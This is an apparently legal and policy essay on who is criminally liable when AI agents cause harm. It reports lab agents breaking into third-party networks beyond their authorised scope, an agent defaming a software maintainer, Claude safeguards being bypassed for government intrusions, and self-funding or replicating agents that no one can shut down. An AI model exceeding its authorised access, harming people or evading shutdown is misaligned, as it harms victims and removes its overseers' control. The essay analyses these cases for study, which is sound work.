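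In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, points out that there is no sign of the companies directing their agents into anyone else's network. He says an agent's own intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that charges would depend on whether prosecutors wanted to make an example of the company. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act supports his view only in part. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, a condition that careless testing does not meet.

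OpenAI reports that one agent noted in its recorded reasoning that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, added "This is arguably unauthorized", and went ahead anyway. If a human hacker had written that, it would be strong evidence of knowledge. But as with the hospital's billing agent, the prosecutor would have to show that an employee had the guilty mind, and no employee had written or read those words at the time. Some legal scholars call an offence with this structure a "hard AI crime". Barring companies from pleading that the AI acted autonomously would not solve the problem, because the prosecutor would still have to prove what a human knew.

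Anthropic's case is harder still to prosecute, because its staff mistakenly believed that the models could not reach any real system, and a person who believes that does not intend to break into one. In one case, the model Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. The Next Web reports this under the heading of "recklessness", meaning a model's tendency to persist with a task even when doing so could cause harm. In criminal law, only a person or a company can be reckless, and such behavior by a model does not make its developer reckless.

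The false tip falls short of a crime for the same reason. Pennsylvania punishes anyone who pretends to give the police information about an offence while knowing that they have none. The Philadelphia tip matches that wording almost exactly, except that no human knew the tip existed.

### The American response

At a congressional hearing in September, FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would reserve its resources for people who create such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said it would be wrong to punish someone who had lawfully created a model that a criminal later altered. Neither case covers the Hugging Face break-in, where the model was not created with criminal intent or later altered by a criminal. A company in OpenAI's position would apparently not be a priority for the FBI, which had announced no investigation into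 any of the laboratories by late September. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law", which leaves open whether the laboratories had.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and head of information security at the software company Ivanti, compares the laboratories to the owner of a tiger. An owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for doing so if the tiger gets out, even though he never wanted it to hurt anyone. Nelson hesitates to say that today's models are tigers without locks, but calls the comparison "probably a decent framework". It fits compensation better than prison, because a court can order the owner to pay for the damage without finding that he knew it would happen. The closest criminal cases are ones such as *People v. Knoller*, but there the dogs had killed someone.

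The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a harder line in public. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he said that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. That roughly describes Anthropic's three break-ins, in which the models had been set to attack and chose real targets by mistake. It does not describe the Hugging Face break-in well, because at least one agent's log recorded that its instructions did not cover the target.

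Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC cannot itself bring criminal charges, so companies risk orders and payments from the inquiry, but no one risks prison. Ferguson also would not hold a developer liable for everything its product does. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, arguing that the maker of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it.

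The Republican senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation. In response to the Philadelphia disclosure, the White House told AI companies to notify victims and fix the problem whenever their models cause such an incident. Its new Super Intelligence Force called this "not optional", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The Force also described Anthropic's incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, The Insider reports. That description is much closer to the language of crime than the FBI director's, but the White House demanded notice and repairs rather than bringing a prosecution.

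### The Australian response

Australia at first seemed readier to prosecute. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By 10 November, when the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, prosecution no longer seemed likely. Albanese called the incident minor, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences.

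The Australian Federal Police gave a different reason, telling a parliamentary inquiry that they had started no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim was the government, which could presumably have reported one. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). So it is hard to say how thoroughly anyone examined whether OpenAI was guilty.

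The review asked the government to consider a separate failure-to-prevent offence for companies that develop a harmful model and do not take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded", in HeadTopics' paraphrase. Under such an offence, prosecutors would not have to prove what the company knew, only that its precautions fell short. But as Știrile ProTV describes it, the offence is aimed at developers, so it might not cover a small firm that runs somebody else's model and never checks on it. For now it is only an option for officials to study. The government plans to introduce its wider AI legislation in 2027.

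To help with tracing, the government also intends to make AI companies report incidents within a fixed time, and expects to give those that do some protection from penalties. This protection is sensible when the evidence is on the developer's own servers, because a company that expects charges has a reason not to look for it. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notifying victims was currently up to them. A Senate inquiry into AI and data centres had asked their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

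Both companies changed their practices even though neither was charged. Anthropic turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and delayed some training runs. It later dropped the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. This fits Nagin's point that exposure can hurt more than a sentence, but the companies also had commercial and safety reasons to act, because an unsafe product is hard to sell and OpenAI's agents had also attacked OpenAI's own network.

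### Whether repetition makes recklessness easier to prove

Recklessness usually means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Before July 2026 a laboratory could say that it had never imagined its agents breaking into another company, and OpenAI did call the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented". That claim will be harder to make after another incident, because Meta and Google have since disclosed similar ones. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has also put on record, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that agents have escaped test environments and accessed government systems.

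Some of the published evidence is specific enough to help a prosecutor. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board they improvised to coordinate. Anyone who now gives a persistent agent an impossible task, with weak safeguards and a possible route to the internet, has had fair warning. If another laboratory's agents misbehaved at the rate found in the British tests, 10 in 122, and each run were independent, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 50 runs would be about 99%. The true figure could be far lower, because some of the British tasks were misconfigured in ways that encouraged the behaviour.

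OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. This admission would be damaging in a civil case. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear* argues that even the word "misconfiguration", which companies use to make an incident sound like bad luck, could become evidence that they breached a duty of care. The same facts might protect OpenAI in a criminal case, because the people who had seen the warning signs were not the people who decided to carry on, and there may be no single employee who knew the risk and took it.

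Repetition therefore helps prosecutors mainly with offences that require only recklessness or negligence, such as some homicide offences or the one Australia is considering. It helps much less with fraud or unauthorised access. A laboratory that knows its agents sometimes break into computers still does not know that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer today. Willful blindness could substitute for that knowledge, but the laboratories have lately been searching their records rather than avoiding them.

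The publicity also makes recklessness easier to prove against some defendants than others. Recklessness depends on what the defendant was actually aware of, and after 2026 no large AI developer can credibly claim to be unaware that agents do this. But the owner of a small marketing firm who rents an agent and tells it to bring in investors may never have heard of Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to prove that he personally knew of the risk, even though he is a more likely source of accidental investment fraud than OpenAI is.

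## Agents with an anonymous deployer, and the people they hire

The agents in the 2026 break-ins belonged to large companies, which could work out what had happened by searching their own logs. But a private person can run an agent at home under an invented name. If that agent defrauds someone, the police have to start from the traces it leaves with other companies, or from any people it paid to help.

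### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human is involved who can show that they understand it. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent looked up his past work and personal information, then published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. He described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

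MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. Users describe an agent's personality in a plain-English "soul" document, then leave the agent to work with little supervision. OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can run without an account because their developers publish the parameters. No company could have switched off every OpenClaw agent, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

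At first nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" in his second post, and in his third he asked whoever ran it to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Somebody came forward in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. This person could post to the agent's blog, which suggests that they controlled the agent, but they gave no name.

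The deployer told Shambaugh that they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The deployer had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Their messages to it were mostly five to ten words long. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me", according to The Shamblog. The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but didn't explain why they had left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its activity stopped.

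Shambaugh had found clues to the deployer's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The deployer was still anonymous when Weiss interviewed him on 9 March for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Shambaugh thought that finding them would take a subpoena to GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, which might produce an email address, and then another to Google, "and maybe you track them down". So there probably were records to follow. But he did not consider the agent's article libellous, and a private person who has no lawsuit to bring cannot force GitHub to hand anything over. The case shows that a victim acting alone may be unable to trace a deployer, but it is weak evidence about what the police could do if the agent had stolen money.

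Finding the deployer would not have settled whether they were to blame. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the deployer directed it, and 5% that a human wrote it and there was no agent. The agent's activity on GitHub ran day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in, according to The Shamblog. The agent also produced long, researched articles faster than a person could have done by hand. But the deployer could have sent it instructions at any time during those hours, and may have invented the soul document they later published. Full logs from the deployer's machine or the model providers might resolve the question, but only the GitHub activity is public.

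A hidden deployer may therefore be blameless, and nobody can tell whether they are until somebody finds them. Anonymity also protected this deployer from the informal penalties that Nagin considers so important, because "the mob" mentioned in the deployer's statement did not know who they were.

### Two intrusions with a human in command

Intent is much less doubtful in the theft from the Mexican government. An unknown person used Claude to break into the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit Security, an Israeli company that investigated the attack, has not attributed it to any group and does not think a foreign government was behind it. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied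 and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts.

The operation lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and took 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026) counts ten agencies and a financial institution as targets, but TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* cites a later Gambit report that counts nine agencies and attributes the whole operation to one attacker.

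An opinion article in Observer treats the theft as a sign that attackers are disappearing from view. It says that the system did not appear to need human instructions at each stage, and that investigators were left with "no clear actor" behind a chain of automated actions. The article comes from Humanity, an identity company, and recommends that AI systems carry a verifiable identity, so it is not neutral. Its description also fits badly with Gambit's findings. Paganini reports that the attacker sent Claude Code more than 1,000 prompts, which is about 20 a day over about seven weeks. Someone who sends that many instructions is a clear actor, even though investigators did not have that person's name.

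*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on crimes that AI agents organise, describes a similar case from the previous November. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, Chinese hackers got around Claude's safeguards and used Claude against 30 targets around the world, succeeding in a small number of cases. Claude did most of the work, including analysing the targets' systems, testing their weaknesses and extracting data, but the hackers had chosen the targets and built the framework for the attack. Anthropic's attribution is more specific than Gambit's, but it names only a country, and a prosecutor has to charge a person. If the hackers were identified, they would move from the hidden category to the out-of-reach one, because China does not extradite its own citizens.

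Both intrusions used a commercial model running on the servers of its developer, Anthropic, so the company could read the prompts and close the accounts. That access has not led to a public identification in either case, and an account with false details doesn't identify its holder.

### Which records lead to a deployer

To find an anonymous deployer, an investigator looks for places where that person had to deal with someone who keeps records. The number of such places depends considerably on where the model runs.

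| Kind of record | What it can reveal | If an open-weight model runs on the deployer's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Account with a model provider | Name, email address, where the user connected from | Missing |
| Payment for the model or for computing | A bank card or other source of funds | Mostly missing |
| Hosting | Who rented the server that runs the agent | Missing for the agent, though a scam's website may still need a host |
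| Chat logs | What the deployer asked for and when | Only on the deployer's machine, if anywhere |
| Accounts on the sites where the agent acts | Email address, times and places of connection | Still there |
| Cash-out points, such as banks and exchanges | Who received the money | Still there if the money leaves cryptocurrency |

The last two rows explain why fraud is easier to trace than a personal attack or an influence operation. An investment scam has to reach its victims through somebody's messaging service, and its deployer usually wants to spend the proceeds. The Prince Group's laundering left a trail to Brooklyn, and investigators could have followed it just as well if software had written to the victims. MJ Rathbun took no money, as far as anyone knows, so the only trail Shambaugh could suggest ran through its accounts. (Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours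 of the story going viral, but he suspects an unconnected opportunist.)

Unlike the other records, chat logs help to prove guilt as well as identity. If a deployer told an agent to swindle pensioners, the prompt is close to a confession. Krook cites *New York Times v. Microsoft* as authority that courts can order the preservation of AI chat logs, which would stop a suspect from deleting them. However, that was a copyright dispute, and such an order is most useful when a company holds the logs. A deployer who runs the model at home may hold the only copy, which police can seize only after finding the deployer by other means.

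Losing one kind of record can therefore lower two of the factors in the probability of punishment. In the earlier made-up example, investigators traced 30% of offenders, 20% of those came to court, and half of those were convicted, for an overall chance of 3%. Suppose that missing accounts and hosting records cut tracing to 15%, and missing logs cut convictions to 30%. The overall chance falls to 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.009, or 0.9%. The penalty would have to be more than three times as heavy to deter the same fraud.

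Running the model at home also removes the company that could notice misuse and cut it off, as Anthropic eventually did in Mexico. Records can be missing even when the deployer has done nothing to avoid them. Shambaugh complains that nothing on the internet ties an agent's actions to a responsible person, a gap that proposals for agent identifiers and registries are meant to fill.

### Innocent helpers and guilty ones

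An agent can hire a person to do something in the physical world, and that person becomes another possible lead. Krook's paper is about these people, whom he calls "taskers". He suggests that an agent with a login and a payment card could post jobs, send messages and pay for work on labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. A newer site, RentAHuman, lets agents hire people directly. One advertisement asked for somebody to meet the agent's "human" outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The site is opaque and relies on cryptocurrency, and some users call it a scam, so it shows little more than that the arrangement is technically possible.

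In Krook's main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent decides to build a pyramid scheme. It hires people online to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. None of these jobs is unlawful in itself, and a person who does only one may not know what the others are for.

Under the English doctrine of *innocent agency*, a person who gets an unwitting helper to carry out a criminal act is guilty as though he had done it himself, and the helper is not guilty. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murdering the child. By the same reasoning, a deployer who uses an AI agent to hire unwitting helpers for a fraud has committed the fraud himself.

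Helpers who know what is going on can be guilty too. An *accessory* is someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime, and English courts can convict him of the same offence. The prosecution must prove that he intentionally gave some help or encouragement. He need not know every detail, but he must know what Lord Goddard, in *Johnson v. Youden*, called "the essential matters" of the offence. A woman who registers a company for a stranger doesn't know them just from doing that, but she does if he has told her that the company exists to collect deposits for a fake trading site.

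Some helpers fall between the two because they suspect something and decide not to ask. Krook thinks a "don't ask questions" approach might be enough to establish a guilty mind under the principle of willful blindness. But a helper needs a reason to be suspicious, and an odd request from an anonymous customer is normal on a site where people pay strangers to deliver soft drinks. The more normal such requests become, the harder it will be to show that a hired person deliberately avoided finding out.

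Krook says the helper's guilt doesn't depend on whether anyone can prosecute the agent, because an accessory can be guilty even when the main offender is not. But the cases behind that rule concerned human offenders. A guilty deployer has committed a fraud for the helper to assist, even if nobody knows his name. If the deployer is blameless, it is less clear that any person has committed a fraud, and a defence lawyer would surely ask what offence the helper is supposed to have assisted.

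### Krook's unknown user and his tally

One of Krook's five scenarios involves an agent whose user nobody can identify. The user escapes liability, and the developer becomes harder to hold liable too. Without the user's prompts, nobody can show whether the agent departed from its instructions, which might point to a defect, or whether the user deliberately broke through its safeguards, which would tend to excuse the developer.

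That leaves the hired person as the only human the police can identify. Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to find a way to hold that person responsible. He also thinks the hired person could provide evidence. An agent might tell them that its user had asked for one thing and that it had decided to do another, and that message could be the only surviving record of what the user wanted.

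For each scenario, Krook asks whether four parties would be liable under current law. His answers are below, with "deployer" in place of his "user".

| Scenario | Deployer | Developer | Hired person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | Depends on knowledge | No |
| Deployer orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge | No |
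| Deployer is unknown | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge | No |
| Group of deployers | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge | No |
| Several agents acting together | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge | No |

Krook counts 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in 1, liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in 10, and not liable in 9. These totals require counting two of the three "unlikely" or "very unlikely" answers as conditional and the third as not liable. He concludes that law reform is clearly needed to prevent crimes for which no one is liable.

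The tally supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. It counts pairs of a hypothetical party and a hypothetical scenario, so "9 of 20" does not measure how often real crimes go unpunished. Five of the nine pairs involve the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario because the law does not recognise it as a person. Of the other 15 pairs, 1 is clearly liable, 10 are conditional and 4 are not liable. A crime also goes unpunished only if everyone in its row escapes liability. That is not certain in any row, because the hired person might have known.

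The table also mixes two kinds of failure. The deployer in the first row did nothing criminal, so he isn't liable. The unknown deployer in the third row may well be guilty under existing law, and would move up to the second row, where the answer is "Yes", as soon as the police identified him. A new offence could change the answer for the first deployer. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent or carelessness, for users whose agents cause harm of a commonly known kind. But a new offence wouldn't help the police identify the unknown deployer.

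### Whether punishing helpers can replace punishing the organiser

Fraudsters already depend on hired helpers called *money mules*, who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on, usually for a fee. Mules are much easier to trace than deployers, since the account carries their name and the victim's bank knows where the payment went. They can also be easier to convict than other helpers. In England, the main money-laundering offences apply to someone who merely suspects that the money comes from crime, a lower bar than knowing the essential matters of a fraud.

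The police can catch mules, which makes them a promising target if certainty of apprehension is what deters, but punishing them affects the organiser mainly by raising the wages he has to pay. Suppose a mule sees a 10% chance of a punishment that he would pay 20,000 dollars to avoid. He will want about 2,000 dollars extra to take the job, which is 4% of the profit for an organiser expecting 50,000 dollars from the fraud. To wipe out the whole profit this way, the punishment would have to be one the mule would pay 500,000 dollars to avoid, a heavy sentence for the least important person in the scheme. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones, punishing mules would probably still act like a tax on the organiser.

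An unwitting mule sees no risk, so he doesn't ask for extra money to take it. This gives the organiser a reason to prefer people who don't understand what they are doing. Harsher penalties for knowing mules would strengthen that preference.

Krook's answer is a duty of care, which he expects courts may come to impose on people who work for AI agents. They would have to take reasonable steps to check that the work is lawful, for example when an agent asks them to accept a huge transfer of money. This is sensible for money mules, because there are few innocent reasons to pass a stranger's money through a personal account. It would do less for the other jobs in his examples, because someone hired to photograph a building or rent a storage unit could make every reasonable enquiry and find nothing wrong. Krook would go further and make hired people strictly liable for commonly known risks, which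 would punish some people who had no real chance to avoid the offence.

Organisers can also replace low-level workers. Some of Cambodia's scam business seems to have continued after thousands of arrests. This is weak evidence about mules, because most of those arrested were presumably scam workers, and nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without the arrests.

Hired people may be more useful to a prosecutor as witnesses than as defendants. In an ordinary gang, the police arrest a mule and offer him leniency for the name of his recruiter, then try the same with the recruiter. A person hired by an agent can name only an account on a website. But the platform may have records of who opened the account and where the wages came from. An agent that hires people through a commercial platform therefore creates some of the records that a deployer avoids by running the model at home.

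### Human criminals hire unwitting helpers too

An obvious objection is that human criminals could always advertise for helpers and tell them nothing, and some do, but this has never made criminal law unworkable. Helpers tend to notice when something is wrong, and courts are used to dealing with those who pretend they didn't. On this view, an agent that hires people is just another dishonest employer, and existing law already covers most of Krook's gap.

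The objection is right about the legal doctrines, which all predate computers. Whether agents change anything in practice depends on how many people they can recruit, how much recruiting them costs, and who might talk.

Software can manage many people at once. Humanity, the company behind the Observer article, used widely available AI tools to create fake dating profiles on Tinder. The profiles engaged 296 users, and 40 of them, about one in seven, agreed to meet in person. At one point the system was holding around 100 conversations at once. The company has an interest in alarming results and reports no comparison with human fraudsters, but agreeing to meet a stranger is at least as big a step as accepting a small paid job. Scale is not new, however, since the Prince Group allegedly ran 76,000 social media accounts with human staff.

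The Prince Group could not run them cheaply. Keeping helpers ignorant is also expensive for a human organiser, who has to divide the work into small, innocent-looking pieces and then recruit, instruct and pay more people. That takes a lot of tedious management, which is presumably one reason why real gangs rely on people who know roughly what they are involved in. An agent can do the management for very little money, though it still has to pay the helpers.

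Each additional helper also raises the chance of discovery. If each one had an independent 2% chance of becoming suspicious and going to the police, the chance that at least one would do so would be 33% with 20 helpers and 87% with 100. The objection is therefore strong for schemes that depend on many innocent people. It is weaker for a fraud that happens almost entirely online and needs only a few money mules, or none if the money stays in cryptocurrency.

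The biggest difference between a human recruiter and an agent is what the police gain when a helper reports one. A human recruiter becomes a suspect who fears prison and can trade information for a lighter sentence, a deal the police can't offer an agent. An agent can still reveal information without one. Claude objected before it helped the attacker in Mexico, and MJ Rathbun published an account of its own configuration before it shut down. If the police get hold of an agent or its logs, they may learn more than any frightened accomplice would tell them.

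But they could not simply believe it. When people argued on GitHub that MJ Rathbun's deployer was responsible for the attack on Shambaugh, the agent replied that it "was deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own account name.

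## Self-funding agents and agents that outlive their owners

MJ Rathbun had a living deployer, who could shut it down and apparently did so when asked. The honest newsletter agent that turns to fraud after its owner dies is a harder case for the law, because nobody is left to switch it off.

Fraud with no person behind it would require an AI agent that has lost its owner, can cover its own costs and turns to fraud without instructions. Several projects since 2024 have tested parts of this scenario, and so far the hardest part has been earning money legitimately.

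### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent needs a model, which it can rent from a provider or, if the model is open-weight, run on a computer it pays for. It needs a host machine to store its memory and run the program that calls the model. It also needs a way to hold and spend money. A self-custodied wallet is the obvious choice, because whoever has the secret key controls the funds and no bank checks their identity. The agent's income has to cover its costs.

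*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) claims that an agent can already pay for its own use of a model, because some services accept cryptocurrency and require no account. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) argues instead that everything an agent does ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an agent may be able to buy what it runs on without a human's help, but most of the places where it could earn money expect a human customer with a phone number.

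Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the income condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs are, in order, running the model, paid tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures. The last can easily be the largest. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, the agent Manus completed only 2.5% to a professional standard, or one in 40. If each attempt cost 10 dollars, a successful job would have to pay 400 dollars just to break even. Models have improved considerably since then, but an agent still pays for its failures.

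### A monthly budget

The most useful public accounts come from an experiment in Japan. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks from March 2026, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents' only assigned task was to keep themselves going. They started with 600 dollars (apparently each), each model call reduced the balance, and an agent that reached zero would stop.

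None of the agents earned enough to keep running, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day to support them. On day 85 an agent called sami made the project's first sale, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of its essays.

The table turns these figures into a 30-day budget, with a more hopeful case next to it.

| 30-day budget in US dollars | OpenLife agent | Blogging agent on a cheap model |
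|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 450 | 720 for the model alone |
| Income | 1.76 | 857 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −448 | +137, before other costs |
| How long savings of 600 dollars would last | 40 days | Indefinitely, if other costs stay below 137 |

The first column treats the allowance as the agent's cost and spreads sami's 5 dollars over 85 days. The second column combines two claims that Qu and colleagues cite. MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run, and a developer reported that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. Nobody has shown that M2.5 could write that blog, or that the blog earned that much again. If the agent's income fell by half, it would lose 291 dollars a month and use up its savings in about 62 days.

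An agent that is losing money can cut its costs by doing less. Early in the OpenLife experiment, a timer woke the agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. But an agent that sleeps more also has less time to earn. Once its savings run out, the model provider and the host stop serving it.

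The average investment fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 cost the victim roughly 118,000 dollars, which would pay for an OpenLife agent for almost 22 years. A few very large losses inflate that average, but a loss of 1% of that amount would still pay for more than two months. The cost of computing therefore limits honest agents much more than dishonest ones, and an agent that is bad at freelance work might survive on an occasional successful fraud.

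### Spore.fun

Some agents have covered their own costs, at least for a time. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a study of Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched in December 2024. Phala rents out computing on machines that contain *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Each agent ran inside one and kept its wallet keys there.

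The agents made money by selling *memecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose value depends almost entirely on attention. A new agent issued its own coin on a trading site called Pump.fun, promoted it on X, and was supposed to use the proceeds to pay rent to Phala. If the coin's market value reached 500,000 dollars, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If it failed to do so within a set period, for example 14 days, the rules required it to destroy itself.

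The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, which is the price of one coin multiplied by the number in existence, but nobody could have sold them all at that price.

Human developers had to intervene in the project, according to the case study, although Phala advertises it as one in which AI agents "evolve without human intervention". Traders and bots known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new coin within moments, which left little for anyone else and wiped out early offspring. The developers wrote software to protect later launches, then rewrote it when the first version annoyed legitimate buyers. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much help are really living in the wild.

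Several parties could also have stopped the agents. The developers had a kill switch that could shut down any of them. Phala owned or coordinated the machines, and even a sealed processor needs somebody to keep it switched on. X could suspend the accounts the agents relied on for publicity, and it required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools. The trading venues could have refused to list the coins.

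If a Spore.fun agent had defrauded someone, the police would have known to contact Tong, a named company founder who discussed the project with researchers. He might not have been guilty, since he might not have known what a great-grandchild of his first agent was telling investors. But even a blameless principal could have used the kill switch as soon as someone told him about the fraud, and failing to use it then would have been much harder to defend.

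The agents' income also depended on a speculative boom. Buyers paid for the novelty of a coin issued by an AI, and the supply of that novelty is limited.

### Truth Terminal and Automaton

Truth Terminal, the best-known "AI millionaire," was even less independent. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher, built it from an open-weight Llama model and gave it limited freedom to post on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it about 50,000 dollars in bitcoin. A cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by its posts, then briefly reached a market value of about a billion dollars.

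Accounts differ on where GOAT came from. Hu and Rong say Truth Terminal issued the coin itself, while the Collective Intelligence Project says it was created in response to the posts. The second account fits better with an October 2024 Daily Dot report, which found nearly half a million dollars in the project's wallet and attributed the money to gifts from memecoin traders. The site rightly doubted that the agent had become rich "all on its own". Gifts are a form of income, but few agents could fund themselves this way.

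Ayrey does not take all of the agent's statements seriously. "Truth Terminal claims to be sentient, but it claims a lot of things," he says in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025). For a prosecutor, the relevant fact is that he was publicly known as its creator throughout.

In February 2026 Sigil Wen launched Automaton, free software for agents that are supposed to pay for themselves. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Wen says an agent with a wallet can rent computing, buy domain names, put applications online and pay for its own model without a human approving each step. His project, Conway Research, defines an automaton as an agent that improves and replicates itself, with "No human operator required", and that stops existing if it cannot pay.

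In an update on the same project page, Wen says he has bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's computing service, so at least some of the infrastructure has a publicly named owner. The agents also check the software site GitHub for updates, which gives whoever controls the code a possible way to change them. The slogan describes what the software is designed to do. Showing that an agent really supports itself would require publishing several months of its income and costs, with no top-ups from its creators.

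### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels, according to what it would take to stop them.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn and spend enough to cover its own costs | The host shuts down its machine, however much money it has |
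| 3. Replicating | Start copies of itself on other machines | Takedowns that outpace new copies |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its strategy and code as conditions change | No single company or person |

OpenLife's agents are at level 1, because the researchers pay their allowance and can halt any of them. Spore.fun's original agent arguably reached level 2. Its offspring ran on the same company's machines and had the same kill switch, so they gave the original agent little of the protection that defines level 3.

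Reaching level 3 takes both money and technical ability. Every copy has running costs, so ten copies of an OpenLife agent would need 4,500 dollars a month. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the technical steps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows success rates rising from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Much stronger models have come out since the report.

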